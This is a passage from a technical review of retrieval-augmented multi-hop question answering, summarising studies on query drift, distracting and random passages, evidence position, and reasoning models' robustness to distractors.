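| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

Kang and Li's DeFT-RAG writes one sub-question at a time, names every entity in it, and uses a small model to discard passages that seem irrelevant. With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, it answered 62.9% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for IRCoT and 41.2% for a single search. Four-hop questions are still very hard to cover.

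Each added step can also introduce an error. For the Darlings question, the LogicRAG system planned all its sub-questions in advance and searched for the city where "the performer" formed before identifying the performer. IRCoT retrieved all three gold passages, and its reasoning included the fact that the band was based in Toronto. But it then relied on a passage about Greyhound buses in Philadelphia and answered with the Philadelphia terminal. Retrieving more evidence would not have prevented this error, because the evidence needed was already in the prompt.

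### How much of the blame belongs to the retriever

When a system answers wrongly without having retrieved a gold passage, either no query would have made the retriever return that passage, or some query would have but the system never sent it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case search drift. A log of the searches looks the same in both cases.

A passage may be missing because the retriever cannot reach it or because the system never searches for it with the right query. To tell these causes apart, the ExecutionRAG experiments compare two systems that share a retriever, collection and answering model and differ only in how they decide what to search for. The baseline, A-RAG, lets GPT-4o-mini choose its own searches. ExecutionRAG adds a list of unanswered sub-questions, aims each search at an open item on the list, and answers only when no item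 is open or its search budget runs out. If ExecutionRAG finds a passage that A-RAG missed, the retriever was able to reach it. A passage that both systems miss may still be reachable through a query that neither tried.

One test question is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star. A-RAG found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it, and used its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. ExecutionRAG identified Frederick Douglass as the publisher from its first search and found his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass, with the next.

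On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Cause of the wrong answer | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| A gold passage was missing | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| The system gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

With the same retriever, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell by 148, while total wrong answers fell by 18. The pattern was similar with a different embedding model, where wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell from 383 to 274 and the total fell from 577 to 572.

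The drop of 148 probably overstates ExecutionRAG's improvement, because the two systems' errors are categorized differently. If ExecutionRAG marks a sub-question as answered without having the evidence and then answers wrongly, this counts as a reasoning error. A-RAG keeps no list of sub-questions, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. If all 138 of ExecutionRAG's reasoning errors were of this kind, 372 of its wrong answers would lack evidence, only 10 fewer than A-RAG's. The true reduction is between 10 and 148. With the other embedding model, the same calculation shows that there may have been no reduction.

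The accuracy figures are better evidence than the error counts that the choice of queries matters. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy according to a judge model rose from 59.8% to 74.3%, although the two systems read almost the same amount of retrieved text. On MuSiQue it rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, which implies 53 fewer errors, not the 18 in the error counts. Wei and colleagues note that those counts come from a separate pass and understate the improvement. On HotpotQA the two systems had about the same accuracy. So some failures that look like the retriever's fault come from badly chosen queries, but the error counts can't show how many.

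Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, studied the same issue one hop at a time. Their system, built on GPT-4.1-mini, wrote a sub-question for each hop and retrieved three passages using BM25. A judge model then decided whether the passages gathered so far were enough to answer the dataset's own sub-question for that hop. On MuSiQue, the gold passage was missing in 30.7% of hops. In another 27.3%, which the paper calls extraction failures, the system had retrieved the gold passage but the judge could not find the fact in it.

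They then replaced BM25 with Contriever, a dense retriever. Among hops where the system had retrieved that hop's own gold passage, extraction failures rose from 598 to 725. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 51.9% to 51.2%.

Mo and colleagues searched the rest of the collection for the fact missing in each "extraction failure" and found that in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases no passage stated it. A system would have to infer the fact or recall it from its weights. So despite the name, most of these failures did not come from the model misreading a passage. Some may also reflect a strict judge. In a check of 200 hops, people and the judge disagreed on 16, and in 12 of those the judge had rejected passages that people found sufficient. The result therefore shows a limit on what retrieval can do with these datasets, and is weak evidence about how well models read.

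Better ranking still helped a lot when a needed passage was missing. Mo and colleagues had the system fetch 20 candidates per hop and keep the best three using a reranker, a model that reads the sub-question and passage together instead of comparing two separate vectors. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. It rose 25 points on questions with a missing gold passage but did not improve on those with extraction failures. Adding passages helped less than replacing them. When the system rephrased every sub-question and appended three more passages each time, accuracy rose 2.7 points overall but fell 2.1 points on three-hop questions. Mo and colleagues attribute that fall to unneeded passages that misled the model at later hops.

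## What makes an irrelevant passage misleading

Some irrelevant passages mislead models far more than others. A model answering the Oxley Highway question will probably ignore a passage about chess titles, but it may well copy an outdated population figure for the right town.

### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this harm one passage at a time. The model receives a question $q$ and a single passage $p$ that does not contain the answer. The prompt includes instructions to answer from the passage, not from the model's own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not hold the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

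$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Amiraz and colleagues score a passage by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gives to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" at the start of its answer, so a probability of 0.97 gives a score of 0.03. This takes little compute because the model processes the prompt only once and doesn't generate any text. To keep useful passages out, they discard any that contain the reference answer or that imply it according to a second model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

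A model that already knows the answer may give it regardless of the passage, and the passage then gets a high score even though it didn't mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score only to rank passages for the same question, and that memory should raise all of those scores by a similar amount. This is a fair defense of the rankings, but it doesn't cover the fixed cutoffs they also use to label passages "hard" (above 0.8) and "weak" (below 0.2). Falcon-3-3B often ignored the instruction to decline, so most of its scores were close to 1, and some of its "hard" passages may be harmless.

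### Kinds of passage

Amiraz and colleagues compared passages that a dense retriever found in Wikipedia with four kinds that they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write:

| Kind | Question | What the passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | When was Abraham Lincoln born? | The birth date of his son Robert |
| Hypothetical | What is a traditional gift for a fifth anniversary? | A custom of hunting trips in ancient Rome |
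| Negated | (not given) | "It is a common misconception that students do not pay tax on earnings" |
| Hedged | (not given) | A method by which the pyramids "may have been built" |

They also tried a modified retriever that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector, $E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$, to find text close to the question but far from the answer. The comparison used $\lambda = 1$ because the results with $\lambda = 2$ were mostly too unrelated to distract, and those with $\lambda = 0.5$ were nearly the same as ordinary search results.

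Ordinary retrieval followed by a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one. Among the written passages, hedged ones were the most distracting on average and related-topic ones the least.

An example suggests why. One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hedged passage reports a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, even though the gold passage was also in the prompt. The related-topic passage names two other films but connects them to other Willie Nelson songs, and the model answered correctly with that passage in the prompt. Naming a wrong film was not enough to mislead the model here, and the passage that did mislead it also linked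 the wrong film to the right song.

Retrieved passages can also mislead a model without containing any false statement. Llama-3.2-3B was asked when the anime series One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network and answered September 29, 2007. The correct answer was April 2005. The wrong date came from a passage about a later English dub on the same channel. All seven models in the study gave this passage a score of 1.0.

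Rankings of passages by distracting effect agreed closely between models. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is mostly a property of the passage, which seems right for the order of the passages but not for the size of the effect. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of at least 0.97 on all three 3-billion-parameter models, 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

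### Adding a distracting passage to the evidence

A model that fails to decline when it has only a bad passage might still answer correctly when it also has a good one. To test this, Amiraz and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They put one irrelevant passage next to the gold passage, tried both orders and averaged the results:

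| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage only (%) | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |

A single hard distractor cut accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 78.5% to 67.1% for Falcon-3-3B. Across all seven models, the loss was between 5.9 and 11.5 points. Passages were classed as hard using each model's own scores, so although the 70B model lost almost as much as the 8B model, it isn't necessarily almost as easy to distract. In each family, more passages distracted the smaller models than the larger ones.

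### Higher ranks and stronger retrievers

Irrelevant passages near the top of a retriever's ranking had a larger distracting effect than those further down, and adding a reranker raised the average effect in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues explain that an irrelevant passage ranks highly because the retriever mistook it for a relevant one, and the answering model may make the same mistake. If the passage still ranks highly after reranking, the reranker has made that mistake too. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) uses the same distraction score and reports that more advanced retrieval pipelines rank more distracting passages near the top.

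Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, gave Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.5-Pro one gold passage mixed with up to about 40 passages that did not contain the answer. The irrelevant passages came from E5 (a strong dense retriever), Contriever, BM25 or random sampling. The better a retriever was at finding useful passages, the more the irrelevant passages it returned lowered accuracy.

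For a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, E5's top five useless passages were all about Nigeria's geography and climate. BM25's included passages about the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, and the random ones included a passage about a church in Ireland. Jin and colleagues labeled one of BM25's passages "not related", although it describes a part of Nigeria where south-west winds bring heavy rain in a wet season that ends in September, and their reference answer is "Till September". Their filter removed only passages containing the answer's exact wording, so some of the "useless" passages may have helped the model. E5 is more likely than BM25 or random selection to find such passages, which would hide some of the harm done by its misleading passages.

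A stronger retriever can still lead to more accurate answers. When Jin and colleagues used each retriever's normal results, without adding a gold passage, Gemma-2-9B answered roughly half the questions correctly with E5, the stronger retriever, and at most about 43% with BM25. But accuracy with E5 peaked earlier and fell faster as they added more passages, so a stronger retriever may work best with fewer passages.

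### Do random passages help?

If passages mislead because they resemble the question, random passages should do little harm. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random passages could even raise accuracy. They tested four small models, including Llama 2 7B, on Natural Questions, with the models' weights compressed to 4 bits per number to save memory. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage held the answer, and the program cut off every answer after 15 tokens.

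Adding topically related passages lowered accuracy, as expected. With one such passage alongside the gold passage, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to between 42.8% and 45.9%, depending on the order of the two. Random passages raised its accuracy slightly when there were many of them and the gold passage came last, right before the question. They lowered it a lot when the gold passage came first or in the middle.

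The most practical result came from a test without a guaranteed gold passage. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's abstract reports this 6.6-point gain as a relative improvement of 35%. Passages from Reddit and strings of random words helped even more. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the extra text keeps the model's attention from concentrating too heavily on a few tokens, but they base this on a hint from earlier research and don't offer a full theory.

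*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these results and then changed the setup one piece at a time. The prompt and the length limit affected the results, but the 4-bit compression did not. Under the original prompt, Llama 3 8B got only 14.6% right with the gold passage alone, and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The gain overstates the benefit of noise, because without random passages 73.6% of the model's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a copy of the length instruction, and adding random passages made this failure less common.

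Mazuryk and colleagues then removed the five-token rule and the "NO-RES" option, put the prompt in the chat format the models had trained on, and allowed answers of up to 100 tokens. Llama 2's accuracy with only the gold passage rose from 60.9% to 81.3%, a far larger gain than random passages gave it under the original prompt and length limit. Adding 14 random passages lowered its accuracy to 78.9%, and four newer models also lost 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a second prompt, which let models say they were unsure, random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about two points but lowered that of the other four models.

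So the benefit in that setting came mostly from a prompt that made the models perform worse when they had only the gold passage. But Mazuryk and colleagues always put the gold passage next to the question, and they did not retest the setting with only retrieved passages on newer models. It is unknown whether random passages still help in that case.

Other tests give different results on how much random text hurts. Gemini-1.5-Pro was robust to random passages in Jin and colleagues' experiment on Natural Questions, but in Yoran and colleagues' tests they lowered a model's score by more than ten points. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and whole documents. For each of 270 questions, it added two or four documents of 10 to 40 pages to the source document. The added documents were either on a similar topic or random, and the random ones came from other questions'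 sets of similar documents, which kept the lengths comparable. With four extra documents, gpt-5-mini's score fell from 76.3% to 74.8% if they were random and to 70.7% if they were similar. Gemini-3.5-flash showed no clear difference between random and similar documents. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a few points are only suggestive.

The main results differ in the prompt, the position of the evidence and the model:

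| Study | Model | Evidence in the prompt | Without random text (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Gold passage last | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Gold passage first | 56.4 | 35.3 |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Four retrieved passages | 18.7 | 25.3 |
| Mazuryk and colleagues, new prompt | Llama 2 7B | Gold passage last | 81.3 | 78.9 |
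| Mazuryk and colleagues, new prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gold passage last | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | gpt-5-mini | Source document | 76.3 | 74.8 |

The rows for Cuconasu and colleagues use 14 or 15 random passages, those for Mazuryk and colleagues use 14, and the last row uses four documents. Random text seems to do little harm when one passage can answer the question, the model is recent, the prompt is sensible and the evidence is easy to find.

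### The first tenth

A retriever usually returns several distracting passages, so it matters whether each one adds the same amount of harm. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled prompts of a fixed length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with gold evidence and distractors. A share of the distractors were hard, meaning that BM25 had retrieved them for the question and a model had checked that they did not contain the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or filler, a few short sentences about grass and sky repeated over and over. Gao and colleagues then raised the hard share from 0% to 100% and measured how much of the total loss came with the first tenth:

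$$\text{Drop ratio} = \frac{A_0 - A_{10}}{A_0 - A_{100}}$$

Here $A_s$ is the accuracy when $s$ percent of the distractors are hard. If every hard distractor reduced accuracy equally, the ratio $(A_0 - A_{10})/(A_0 - A_{100})$ would be 0.1. With filler and 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% on HotpotQA with no hard distractors, 76.0% when a tenth were hard and 69.0% when all were, so the ratio is 14/21, or about 0.67.

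The explanation that Gao and colleagues offer rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the earlier tokens of a prompt when it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so text that attracts attention takes it from the gold passage. If $p$ is the hard share, the attention left for the gold passage in a long prompt is roughly

$$\alpha(p) \approx \frac{1}{a} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + p\left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)}$$

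where $a$ is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are filler, and $b$ is their total pull if all are hard. In Llama-3.1-8B, the parts of the network that look up information gave a hard token about 340 times the weight of a filler token. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they therefore take 34/(34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the attention that goes to distractors. Making the rest hard as well changes little.

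The formula correctly predicts the direction and curvature of the curve, but not the size of the drop. With a ratio of 340, making 1% of the distractors hard should cut attention to the gold passage by more than three quarters. Yet with 1% hard distractors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 87.0% to 85.5%, so a model can evidently still use a passage that receives a small share of its attention.

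In a 128,000-token prompt, "the first tenth" is about 100 passages, more than most systems ever retrieve. In a 4,000-token prompt, where a tenth is only about three passages, the drop ratio for Qwen3-Next-80B on HotpotQA was about 0.29. Most ordinary systems are at the other end of the curve, because nearly all the useless passages in their prompts are ones that a retriever ranked highly. This makes partial filtering less attractive. When Gao and colleagues removed either hard or random distractors from long prompts, both gave almost the same improvement until the prompt was down to about 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors did better only when almost none were left.

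### Questions that need two passages

Most of this evidence comes from single-hop questions. Amiraz, Cuconasu, Mazuryk and their colleagues used datasets where one passage is normally enough, Jin and colleagues' comparison of retrievers used two such datasets, and Luo and colleagues tied each question to one document. Gao and colleagues are the exception, because HotpotQA is one of their four datasets. Their results with 128,000 tokens suggest that random passages are much more harmful when the question needs two facts:

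| Model | Dataset | Filler (%) | Random passages (%) | Hard distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Natural Questions | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | HotpotQA | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

On Natural Questions, random passages did not lower the larger model's score, but hard ones lowered it by 14 points. On HotpotQA, either kind lowered it by 21 points. Each score comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of two or three points, so the difference between the datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. The datasets may differ because real evidence stands out against repeated filler, and because finding two pieces of evidence among a thousand ordinary passages is hard whatever the other passages are about. With 4,000 tokens, random passages lowered the larger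 model's HotpotQA score by 3.5 points and hard ones by 7, so resemblance to the question still seems to matter with a typical number of retrieved passages.

The distracting effect would also need a new definition for multi-hop questions. Amiraz and colleagues' filter removes only passages that contain or imply the answer, so a passage with only one of the two needed facts would count as irrelevant. If that passage helped a model answer correctly, it would be scored as highly distracting.

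## How distraction breaks a multi-step answer

When a system answers a multi-hop question in steps, a distracting passage can do harm at more points. The Oxley Highway runs between Port Macquarie on the coast and the inland village of Nevertire. Suppose a question asks how many people lived in the town at the highway's coastal end in June 2016, but the model's first sub-question is "Where does the Oxley Highway end?", without the word "coastal". If the retriever returns a passage about the inland end, the model answers "Nevertire" and then searches for the village's population in June 2016. The retriever may return an accurate passage, and the model may copy the right figure from it. The final answer is wrong, although the only mistake was in the first step and the last search looks successful.

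### Good, poor and random passages at every step

Yoran and colleagues measured this kind of harm with Llama-2-13B. Their prompt contained four to six worked examples in the Self-Ask format, in which the model writes its own follow-up questions. The system searched Google for the original question and every follow-up question, and added a passage to the prompt each time. Depending on the run, this was the top-ranked passage, the lowest-ranked one (usually ninth or tenth), or a random passage.

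Besides Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they used Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, and two datasets whose questions do not spell out the steps. StrategyQA has yes/no questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, and Fermi asks for rough estimates. When the worked examples contained a mixture of top-ranked and low-ranked passages, the model scored as follows:

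| Dataset | No passages | Top-ranked | Low-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 13.8 |

Even the top-ranked passage lowered the score on StrategyQA and Fermi. Random passages lowered scores the most on all five datasets, although in most of the single-hop tests described earlier they lowered scores less than passages that resembled the question.

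Much of the difference comes from chains that never finished. Yoran and colleagues allowed five steps per question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 0.4% of runs with top-ranked passages had no final answer by then. With random passages the share was 37.0%, usually because the model had entered a loop. These unfinished runs score zero. The runs that did finish scored about 6 points lower than the same questions without passages, which lowers the score over the whole dataset by only about 4 points. The unfinished runs must therefore account for roughly 11 of the 14.5 points lost. A single-hop test cannot show this kind of failure because it has no next step.

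The worked examples also affected how much harm the passages did. Given random passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model scored 27.0 when the examples contained no passages, 17.5 when they contained the mixture, and 13.7 when each contained the top-ranked passage. Yoran and colleagues conclude that examples with passages encourage the model to rely too much on retrieved text. Examples without passages worked better even when the model received the top-ranked passage (56.0 against 51.6 for examples with top-ranked passages).

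### Where the chain goes wrong

Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the model was scored right without passages and wrong with them, 40 for each combination of three datasets and two kinds of passage (low-ranked and random). The passage had caused an error in 73% of the cases. The others were mostly acceptable answers that the automatic scoring had rejected, or questions that the model had originally got right by luck, through faulty steps.

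On Natural Questions, where each question takes only one step, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked passages but only 37% with random ones. So a random passage often led the model to a wrong answer that presumably came from its weights. Checking whether the model copied its answer from the passage would miss most of the errors with random passages.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of the errors with low-ranked passages were in intermediate answers, where the model asked a sensible sub-question but answered it wrongly. With random passages, 60% of the errors were in the intermediate questions. This is probably because a low-ranked passage is still roughly on topic and so offers a plausible wrong answer, while a random one changes the topic of the reasoning. On StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the steps itself, most errors were in the intermediate questions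 even with low-ranked passages (77%). Each percentage comes from at most 40 cases and could easily be off by ten points.

An error in an intermediate answer is easier to catch, because a program can compare the answer with the passage. Yoran and colleagues did this with a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. If it found any sub-question and answer that the passages did not support, the system discarded all the passages and used the answer the model had given without them. With random passages, this raised the 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 17.5 back to 32.0, the score without any passages. But with top-ranked passages, it lowered the score from 53.1 to 39.0. The checker gave low support to 83% of the questions in that condition, even though the passages had raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. The check is especially strict for long chains, because one mistaken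 rejection discards the evidence for every step.

### More paragraphs around the same evidence

In Yoran and colleagues' tests, a worse passage usually also meant missing evidence. Barati and colleagues kept the evidence fixed on HotpotQA and added other text around it, in a single prompt without further searches. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and chose the two "similar" paragraphs by comparing the vectors of the question and the candidates. The token F1 scores were:

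| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.76 | 41.85 |
| Gold sentences | 74.52 | 80.04 |
| Gold paragraphs | 72.44 | 79.23 |
| Gold paragraphs and the two most similar others | 65.53 | 70.96 |
| All candidate paragraphs, usually ten | 57.20 | 58.61 |

The extra sentences in the gold paragraphs lowered the 8B model's score by only 2.1 points and the 70B model's by 0.8, so nearly all of the 17-to-21-point loss comes from the other paragraphs. The two most similar paragraphs lowered the 8B model's score by 6.9 points, or about 3.5 each. The remaining paragraphs, usually six, lowered it by another 8.3, or about 1.4 each. The pattern was the same for the 70B model. Barati and colleagues always added the similar paragraphs first, so the experiment cannot show whether similar paragraphs are more harmful or whether the first few extra paragraphs do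 more harm than later ones, whatever they contain.

The larger model led by 5.5 points when given the gold sentences, but by only 1.4 when given all the paragraphs. It had more knowledge and used clean evidence better, but its score fell more when the prompt contained distractors.

The 8B model lost more points on bridge questions (18.2) than on comparison questions (13.6), and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This makes sense because a bridge question leaves one entity unnamed, and each additional paragraph can introduce another candidate for it.

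### A false chain that holds together

Distracting paragraphs can form a complete but wrong chain of their own. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built such chains for HotpotQA. One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. According to the gold paragraphs, the team played at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has a capacity of 4,000. Bhuiya and colleagues' program changed "home" to "playoff" in the first sub-question, and GPT-4 wrote two paragraphs to fit. One places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena's capacity as 4,500.

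Neither paragraph contradicts the gold ones, and a careful reader can dismiss both because the question is about home games. The new paragraphs replaced existing non-gold ones, so the prompt still contained two gold paragraphs and eight others. The table shows the F1 scores, followed by the points lost when the new paragraphs formed a linked chain and when they came from different altered questions:

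| Model | Original paragraphs | With false paragraphs | Loss, linked | Loss, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 |

A linked chain of false paragraphs did more harm than separate ones for three of the four models. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly with both. With four false paragraphs instead of two, GPT-3.5 lost 35 points, and GPT-4, which had written the paragraphs, lost 14.

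Bhuiya and colleagues also tried Jiang and Bansal's altered paragraphs, which do not connect to one another. These paragraphs had misled an older model, but they did not reduce the scores of the two Llama-2 models or Mixtral. The newer models were apparently better at ignoring matching words but could still be misled by a consistent story with one wrong detail.

GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs as distractors, so the performance losses do not show how often an ordinary retriever would cause such errors. The situation is common enough, though, since a real collection may easily describe two arenas for one team.

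Models also fail to connect facts even when the passages contain no false chain. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions that people had split into two sub-questions, Llama-2-13B answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong 25% of the time. For another 11%, it answered the full question correctly despite getting the sub-questions wrong, which suggests a shortcut or a lucky guess.

### Where the gold passages sit

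Models often use text in the middle of a long prompt less than text near either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". When a question needs two gold passages, the distance between them might matter as well as their positions.

In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two 7-billion-parameter models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, placing the gold passages at different positions among 20 passages. GPT-3.5 and one of the smaller models, MPT-7B, were generally more accurate when the gold passages were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Asking the models to reason step by step helped both of them in most settings, but position still mattered. Shortening every passage to a summary or a list of facts reduced the effect of position but lowered their accuracy overall, probably because it removed needed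 facts, and a multi-step answer fails if any one of those is missing.

Zhang and colleagues disagree about distance, finding that the space between the two gold documents usually affected accuracy less than where the pair sat in the context. They gave models two gold documents and 16 others, and divided the 18 positions into three blocks of six. On MuSiQue, moving the second gold document away from the first within a block usually changed accuracy by no more than about three points, while moving both to a different block changed it by up to 14.75 points. With one gold document in each of two blocks, Qwen2.5-14B scored 29.1% when they were 12 places apart, in the first and last blocks, and 30.1% when they were six places apart, in the first and middle blocks.

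The main result, called the "weakest link effect", is that the document that is harder to notice limits the whole answer. Ministral-8B got 29.7% right with both gold documents in the first block and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it got 21.5%, which is below the 24.2% average of those two scores.

A simpler rule explains part of this. If the model has to notice each document independently, with probability $p_B$ in the first block and $p_M$ in the middle, and answers equally well once it has noticed both, the mixed score should be the geometric mean of the other two:

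$$\sqrt{29.7 \times 18.7} \approx 23.6$$

The actual score is even lower, so the weaker position has more influence than independence would predict. But the score is almost three points higher than when both documents are in the middle, so the weaker position does not fully determine it.

Neither study fully separates the effect of the distance between passages from the effect of their position in the prompt. In their within-block tests, Zhang and colleagues kept the first gold document at the start of the block, so moving the second one away also moved it deeper into the prompt. On one type of 2WikiMultiHopQA question, this move lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 36.6% to 25.0% when the documents were in the first block, a much larger effect than on MuSiQue. Baker and colleagues tried at most nine layouts per question, and separating the passages necessarily changed their positions too.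 The comparison between 12 places and six suggests that position matters more, but placing related passages together may still help a little.

Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that directed the model to the two gold documents. When both were in the last block, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. So the models could combine the facts needed for many of the questions they had missed, once they knew where to look. The added sentence also identifies the 16 documents to ignore, as the paper acknowledges, so it removes distraction as well as the effect of position. A real system could not write this sentence without already knowing which documents are gold.

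### Do reasoning models resist distraction?

A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, which gives it a chance to check each passage against the question. Two results from 2026 conflict on whether this helps.

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on 18 documents, two gold and 16 distractors, with its accuracy on the two gold documents alone. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B, which does not write out long reasoning by default, fell from 40.45% with the gold documents alone to an average of 23.28% with the distractors added. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode scored 44.70% with the gold documents alone, and according to the main text it did as well or better with the distractors added. However, the appendix lists the thinking mode among the models that lost accuracy on MuSiQue with distractors. Naming the gold documents also raised the thinking mode's accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points,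 so it was still missing some evidence. The safest conclusion is that thinking greatly reduced the loss.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found large losses in reasoning models, including much stronger ones. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes existing test questions and adds random documents, unrelated chat logs or "hard" distractors that resemble the question. The MuSiQue scores include:

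| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

These scores are Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Lee and colleagues used eight attempts for datasets like MuSiQue that do not specify a number of attempts. A model that answers a question correctly on a quarter of its attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 37.4 therefore means that it tended to fail all eight attempts on most questions, so the distractors were causing more than occasional slips.

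The two studies also seem to have used different distractors. Zhang and colleagues used the ones that come with MuSiQue, which often have little to do with the question. For a question about the county where the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born, one distractor describes the Minsk Region of Belarus, so a model that checks each passage can easily dismiss it.

It is unclear how Lee and colleagues made their hard distractors. According to the main text, a language model wrote them from each benchmark's questions, under instructions to make them plausible and on topic without changing the answer. According to an appendix, Lee and colleagues reused the distractors already in the benchmark for retrieval datasets, including MuSiQue. If the appendix is right, the two studies' results conflict, because a 4-billion-parameter relative of Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0 to 16.2 on nearly the same distractors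 that barely affected Qwen3-8B. The same appendix also lists most distractors in NoisyBench as longer than 12,000 tokens, which supports the main text because 18 MuSiQue paragraphs of typical length total only about 2,000. But the 12,000-token figure also covers random documents and chat logs, so it isn't conclusive.

If the distractors were different, the results are fairly consistent. Thinking helps a model find evidence among passages that are clearly about something else. It helps much less when the passages seem to answer the question, because the model can reason from them.

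Lee and colleagues' measurements of the models' written reasoning support this. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning and answered less accurately. The researchers also generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. On MuSiQue, longer answers tended to be more accurate without distractors but less accurate with hard distractors. Because this compares answers to the same question, the pattern isn't just a result of harder questions getting longer answers. It still doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused.

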